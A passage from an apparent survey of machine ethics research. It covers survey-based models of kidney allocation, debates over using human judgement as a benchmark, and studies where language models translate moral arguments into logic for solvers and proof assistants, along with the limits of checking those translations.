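The 80% accuracy in the heart study and the 79% accuracy in the queue study are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how stable people's answers were. A perfect model of people whose answers change could get the same score as a poor model of people whose answers are stable. Repeating some of the test questions would help to distinguish these cases.

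Testing only on stable answers would not solve the problem. In two of the three uncontroversial pairs, one patient had the stronger claim on every feature where the two differed, assuming that more years of life, more dependants, a longer wait, more working hours and a healthier weight all count in a patient's favour. Any model that makes the same assumption gets both pairs right, however important it takes each feature to be. Only the harder questions can show which values outweigh which, and people answer those less consistently.

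If a logic treats two outcomes as incomparable, we might expect people to reverse their answers on that pair more often than on others. Reversals could also mean that choosing either patient is equally good. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could slightly improve one patient's prospects, as with the compensation in the travel ban example, and see whether the reversals stop.

### Reasoning that fixed weights miss

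Even stable answers may not fit a weighted sum. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they decide who should get a kidney. Ten treated a feature non-linearly, for example by using a threshold. Some simplified the decision by considering fewer features, and some gave patients points for favourable features. Six expressed uncertainty, some because they wanted more information about the patients, and four changed their opinions during the interview.

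A modeller can accommodate some thresholds just by choosing a different feature. Suppose someone cares whether a patient has children but not how many. A fixed weight on the number of children would wrongly favour a parent of two over a parent of one, but a weight on "has children" would not.

Other shortcuts cause more trouble. For example, someone might decide by years of life gained, but use the number of dependants when the difference is less than five years.

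| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 13 | 1 |
| Z | 16 | 0 |

A respondent may prefer patient X to Y and Y to Z because the preferred patient in each pair has more dependants, but prefer Z to X because their ages differ by six years. She could apply this conditional value preference the same way every day, and her answers would still form a cycle. No set of weights, and no transitive ordering of the patients, can match all three answers, so a transitive model can agree with her on at most two.

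Keswani and colleagues think a model should capture how people deliberate and simplify, but not the noise in how they apply their own well-considered rules. The two can be hard to tell apart. A participant's answer may change because she is tired, which is noise, but it may also change because she has thought more about the case. If she has, a model that gives her considered verdict would score worse on a test based on first answers.

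### Should human judgement be the standard?

One reason to use people's judgements is that there is no agreed alternative. Freedman and colleagues point out that ethicists support many different theories, that it is hard to justify programming any one into a machine, and that the theories are often too vague to apply. Letting people choose the relevant features makes the choice less arbitrary. It also seems fair to consult the people a policy will affect.

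Many who hold this view would use only considered judgements. Rawls's conditions for such judgements include that the person be reasonably well informed, but participants in the kidney studies received no expert advice. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants spent a median of six or seven seconds on a controversial pair. Surveys could give people more information and time, and let them revise their answers.

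The majority could still be wrong. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject. The researchers therefore included only features that more people wanted to consider than to ignore. This excluded race, but they admit that subtler bias could remain. Asking the same question many times doesn't help, because a prejudice can be as stable as any other opinion.

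Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that collecting people's judgements cannot replace moral theory, because someone still has to decide who counts, how to measure their judgements, and how to combine them. The kidney study made these choices by surveying online workers rather than patients and donors, requiring an answer to every pair, and combining everyone's answers into a single score for each kind of patient. A defender of public judgement can reply that any method involves such choices, and that these can at least be stated openly and changed, but would still be conceding that a survey doesn't settle them.

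LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), go further and argue that no benchmark of ethics is possible. A benchmark measures performance on a dataset, so it needs correct answers. Researchers often build ethics benchmarks from moral dilemmas, but philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. For example, a utilitarian would push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five, while a Kantian would refuse to use a person as a means. Scoring one of these answers as correct assumes that there are objective moral facts, and LaCroix and Luccioni hold that AI researchers are not usually entitled to this assumption.

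They would rather speak of values, which forces researchers to specify what the values are and who holds them. On this approach, a survey can still test a formal model, as long as researchers claim only that the model predicts 85% of these 82 people's answers. Calling the model "85% ethical" would require a theory of moral truth. However, predicting those 82 people's answers gives no reason to let their values decide who receives a kidney.

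Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, raise a different problem, which arises even if everyone agrees on the values. Some researchers hold that a system is correct by construction if stakeholders approve an explicit list of values and priorities. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect, which, among other things, forbids achieving a good effect through a bad one. The developers gave a small negative value to having the lights on, because lighting uses resources, and a large positive value to people being safe.

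If a fire broke out in the dark, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see to leave. The lights were a bad effect that helped to cause a good one, so the system ruled out the evacuation. Each rule looks reasonable, and stakeholders could easily have approved all of them without noticing this consequence. The developers couldn't agree on a solution, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further effect of the lights, so that it would no longer be a means to the evacuation.

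They propose verifying two kinds of property instead. One is that the program follows its ethical theory. For a robot governed by Asimov's laws, they checked every possible ranking of two or three tasks and confirmed that the robot broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. The other is that the system does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating when there is a fire.

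The scenario tests still depend on human judgement, since someone has to say what the right thing to do is. The smart home example is therefore an argument against relying on people's approval of general rules, but not against using their judgements about particular cases. Those judgements make a good test when nearly everyone agrees, as in the fire scenario. They offer much less guidance on the second controversial kidney pair, where 53% of the answers favoured one patient and 47% the other.

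## Language models that translate moral arguments into logic

Experts had to write the axioms by hand for every formal model described so far, which takes time, so the models stay small. The legal encoding covers two disputes about animals, and the encoding of Parfit's mere addition argument rests on three judgements. Language models can now draft such formulas from ordinary text in seconds, which researchers call autoformalisation. A solver or proof assistant can work out what follows from the formulas, but it cannot check whether they match the meaning of the text, so it can produce a valid proof from a wrong translation.

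### Finding dilemmas in novels

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used automatic translation to collect moral dilemmas for training a language model. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, searched *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* for dilemmas. For each one, it wrote constraints on true-or-false variables. The premise P describes the situation, and D₁ and D₂ describe what two competing duties require. Z3, a constraint solver, accepted a dilemma only if it passed three tests:

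- P and D₁ can be true together.
- P and D₂ can be true together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true.

Someone in such a situation can fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

The instructions to the larger model include an example in which a man steals bread for his sister's starving child. Let S be "the child is starving", L "the man has a legal way to get food" and T "he steals the bread". The example is then:

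P = S ∧ ¬L ∧ T

D₁ = S → T (compassion)

D₂ = ¬T (obedience to the law)

This example fails the second test because P already contains the theft that D₂ forbids. A novel describes what the man did, but the premise of a dilemma should describe his situation before he decides. If we delete T from P, the example passes all three tests.

Other encodings had the same fault. The team also had a model invent 130 dilemmas, of which 101 passed. Twenty failed because a person could fulfil both duties at once. Most of the remaining nine failed because one of the duties contradicted a fact in the premise.

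Passing the tests is only weak evidence of a real dilemma. The instructions recommend giving the duties opposite requirements, such as T and ¬T, which conflict in any story. If the man could have borrowed bread from a neighbour and the model left this out, Z3 would not detect the omission. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding rather than the novel.

They also point out that the encoding treats both duties as absolute, so it cannot express that one outweighs the other. It therefore cannot represent a conditional value preference. They suggest soft constraints, whose weights would let several lesser duties together outweigh a greater one.

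### Decisive but easily led

The team used the 156 dilemmas to train a smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, on the theory that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge better. They combined each dilemma with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which made 780 prompts. For each prompt, the training had three steps:

1. The model wrote eight answers that resolved the dilemma by the assigned theory.
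2. The same model compared all 28 pairs of answers, in both orders, and picked the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. The training procedure turned these results into scores, with a penalty for long answers, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The comparisons did not use Z3, so nothing formal constrained how the model resolved a dilemma. To check the model's judgment, the team tested it on arguments that people had already rated. Before training, it gave no stable verdict on a third of the pairs of arguments and agreed with the human ratings on 78.5% of the rest.

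The team then tested the model on moral questions from outside the training data.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
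| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive, but its judgement did not improve. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and the reward favoured those first two words more than any other feature of style. The figures for framing are uncertain because the model rated its own answers. When a larger model rated them, the figure was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. Both models' ratings showed an increase, but at different levels.

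The gain in consistency did not require training. With four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, only 2.1% of its verdicts changed with the order, and it sided with both narrators in 26.8% of cases. But with this prompt it accepted the user's framing 29.0% of the time.

These results come from one model size and one training run per version. Two further runs, one of them on the invented dilemmas, also made verdicts more stable without improving judgement. The results show that stable verdicts are poor evidence of good judgement. The study cannot show whether the solver's tests helped, because the runs used only dilemmas that had passed them.

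### Which logic to translate into

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested whether the choice of logic affects how often a language model and a theorem prover reach a proof. They assembled 103 cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation in plain English of how one leads to the other. GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both from 2024, translated the cases into four logics, which the team had embedded in Isabelle/HOL by the LogiKEy method:

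- First-order logic has no operator for obligation, so even the rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted needs its own axiom.
- KD has this rule built in. It is the standard deontic logic that could not express the seaside town's rules about dogs and fences.
- System E is the logic of conditional obligation that Parent and Benzmüller applied to Parfit's puzzle.
- Carmo and Jones's logic also separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen given the facts, including past violations.

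Isabelle checked that the formulas were well formed and consistent, then searched for a proof. If it found none, the language model received the failed step, revised the explanation and tried again, up to three times. The table below gives the number of cases that ended with a proof, with DeepSeek's result before GPT-4o's.

| Type of case | First-order | KD | System E | Carmo–Jones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
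| Classical logic (5) | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Common sense (10) | 9 / 8 | 7 / 5 | 7 / 6 | 4 / 5 |
| Default assumptions (17) | 9 / 12 | 14 / 13 | 10 / 11 | 9 / 15 |
| Obligation, permission, necessity (24) | 14 / 11 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 15 |
| Bioethics (47) | 7 / 6 | 32 / 36 | 25 / 18 | 31 / 39 |
| All (103) | 44 / 41 | 79 / 80 | 62 / 53 | 63 / 77 |

KD did best overall. First-order logic did best on common sense but very badly on bioethics. The more elaborate logics were harder to write correctly. For example, DeepSeek's syntax error rate was 19.4% with Carmo and Jones's logic, compared with 3.9% with first-order logic. The gap in bioethics is large enough to be convincing, but the common-sense result is based on only ten cases.

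A proof in this study doesn't mean that the original argument was valid, because the language model could add premises. In one bioethics case, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat him. Only the version in Carmo and Jones's logic was proved, and for that proof GPT-4o added the premise that the obligation to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

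That is a conditional value preference, and it answers the question the case raises. The translation turned it into a conditional obligation to treat the patient if his refusal is not autonomous, so the formula no longer contains the comparison between the two values.

Making a hidden premise explicit is useful because readers can then dispute it. But Farjami and colleagues did not score whether the translations and added premises were faithful to the original arguments. A logic could therefore do well in the table partly because it makes missing premises easy to add.

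### A valid proof of the wrong claim

The bread example has another fault, which survives when we delete T from the premise. Whether the man has a legal way to get food appears in P but in neither duty. D₁ requires theft whenever the child is starving, whereas the duty in the story surely depends on both conditions:

(S ∧ ¬L) → T

In the story, the two formulas have the same consequences, because L is false. Now suppose that the man has enough money to buy bread:

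1. The child is starving, so S is true.
2. D₁ is S → T.
3. Therefore T, so compassion requires him to steal the bread.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. Z3 would also accept the new case as a dilemma, because the law still forbids the theft. With the correct condition, the man could fulfil both duties by buying the bread, and Z3 would reject the case. No test that uses only the facts of the original story can reveal the mistake.

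### Checking a translation

One way to check the formula is to have a second model, which has not seen the original text, translate it back into English: "If the child is starving, the man steals the bread." Someone then compares this sentence with the original. The missing condition is easy to spot here but would be much harder to find among several pages of axioms. The check also relies on the names of the variables. If another axiom defined "starving" as "hungry", the English sentence would look the same.

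Language models could do the comparison, but their reliability varies widely. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini check formal statements directly against their source sentences and compared its verdicts with human annotations. The model missed 9.8% of the unfaithful statements in a set of competition mathematics, 24.7% in e-SNLI (a set of everyday inferences), and 73.3% in a set of undergraduate mathematics. The experiment did not test back-translation, but a model needs much the same ability to compare a back-translation with the original.

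Their results also show that a prover's acceptance is weak evidence that a translation preserves the original meaning. On e-SNLI, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final translations, but only 63.3% both passed this check and were judged faithful by another model. The second figure is rough, since that model agreed with human annotators on only 70.2% of e-SNLI items.

Repeated repair can also introduce errors. In a hand-checked sample from e-SNLI, it corrected 16% of the translations but spoiled 8% that had been right. In one case, the system added the premise that x is human, which was not in the source, and the checking model did not flag it. The bioethics results may contain similar errors, because Farjami and colleagues used a similar repair loop.

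Another check is to compare independent translations. If one language model writes S → T and another writes (S ∧ ¬L) → T, a model finder can produce a case where the formulas differ: the child is starving, the man can buy bread, and he does not steal. Such a disagreement helps to locate a mistake, but agreement is weaker evidence because two language models with similar training may drop the same condition. The language models may also choose different variables, which somebody has to match up before the prover can compare the formulas. Generating more candidates also takes more computation, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) acknowledges of its own method, which samples several paths and calls a solver.

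People can judge the separating case without reading any logic, by saying whether a man who can buy bread and does not steal it has failed in his duty. Lomfeld checked the structures behind the legal encoding in a similar way. But the absurd proof has no countermodel, because its conclusion follows from the mistranslated duty, so the software needs a rival translation, or it has to show people situations that the formula rules out and ask whether they should be possible. With many variables, it can show only a small share of these situations. People's answers may also be unstable, as they were for the controversial kidney pairs, though questions about what a rule means may be easier to answer consistently.

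Another way to test a translator is to give it a deliberately broken argument. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it invalid. Translation systems then turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove and to refute each result. If the altered version has a proof, the translator has probably corrected the mistake without flagging it. In one example, the translator changed x from a real number to a natural number. This made the assumption that 3ˣ = 5 impossible to satisfy, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

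All four specialised translators often made such silent corrections, and the one that handled correct steps best made them most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made fewer. Failing this test is strong evidence of unfaithful translation, but an unfaithful translator could still pass by changing what the argument is about while preserving whether each step is valid.

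The same test could work for moral arguments. We could change the feverish patient from "severely confused" to "fully competent" and run the system again. If it still proved that one ought to treat him, the translation or an added premise would have removed the condition about his competence. The results would be harder to interpret than in mathematics, because moral arguments leave many premises unstated. An altered argument might be incomplete rather than invalid, and a translator that supplies the missing premises may be doing what a charitable reader would do.

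### When the model also chooses the axioms

Language models can also write new arguments. Impossibility theorems in ethics seem suitable, because a proof assistant can check the proof, and anyone who accepts it must give up at least one of the theorem's assumptions. In an informal trial, someone asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for new theorems of this kind in three separate sessions. The trial was too small to show what current models can do, but the faults in the proofs are instructive.

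According to one theorem, allowing for moral uncertainty does not avoid Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility result in population ethics. A critic replied that this is fairly obvious, since the original theorem applies to any total, transitive ranking of populations, including one that takes uncertainty into account. The proof also introduced an axiom that it never used, which Sledgehammer would have exposed. In another session, the result followed entirely from the definition of a single term, and the third session produced a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970.

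The critic also objected to an axiom in one of the population proofs. It required a ranking of any two populations that differ by at most "some fixed bounded amount", such as one extra person or a small change in one person's welfare. But any two populations differ by *some* bounded amount. If d(A, B) is the number of small changes needed to turn A into B, the axiom has two readings:

- There is a number K such that A and B are comparable whenever d(A, B) ≤ K.
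- A and B are comparable whenever there is a number K such that d(A, B) ≤ K.

On the second reading, the axiom covers every pair of finite populations, so the ordering must be total. The first reading allows some populations to be incomparable. Suppose K is 1, A and B are each one change away from C, and C is better than both. A and B are two changes apart, so the axiom doesn't require them to be comparable, and transitivity doesn't either.

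A proof that needs the second reading would therefore assume that all populations are comparable, even though its stated assumption covers only near neighbours. Anyone who thinks that some populations are incomparable could immediately reject the proof. The critic had not checked all of it, so it is still unclear which reading the proof needs. Writing the axiom in Isabelle or Lean would require choosing a reading, because the two formulas put the quantifier over K in different places, but the software would accept either formula.

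Human authors make similar mistakes. The person who ran the trial summarised John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for utilitarianism as requiring each individual's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the group to respect unanimous preferences. The critic pointed out that the group's own preferences must also satisfy those axioms. Without this condition, Harsanyi's conclusion does not follow.
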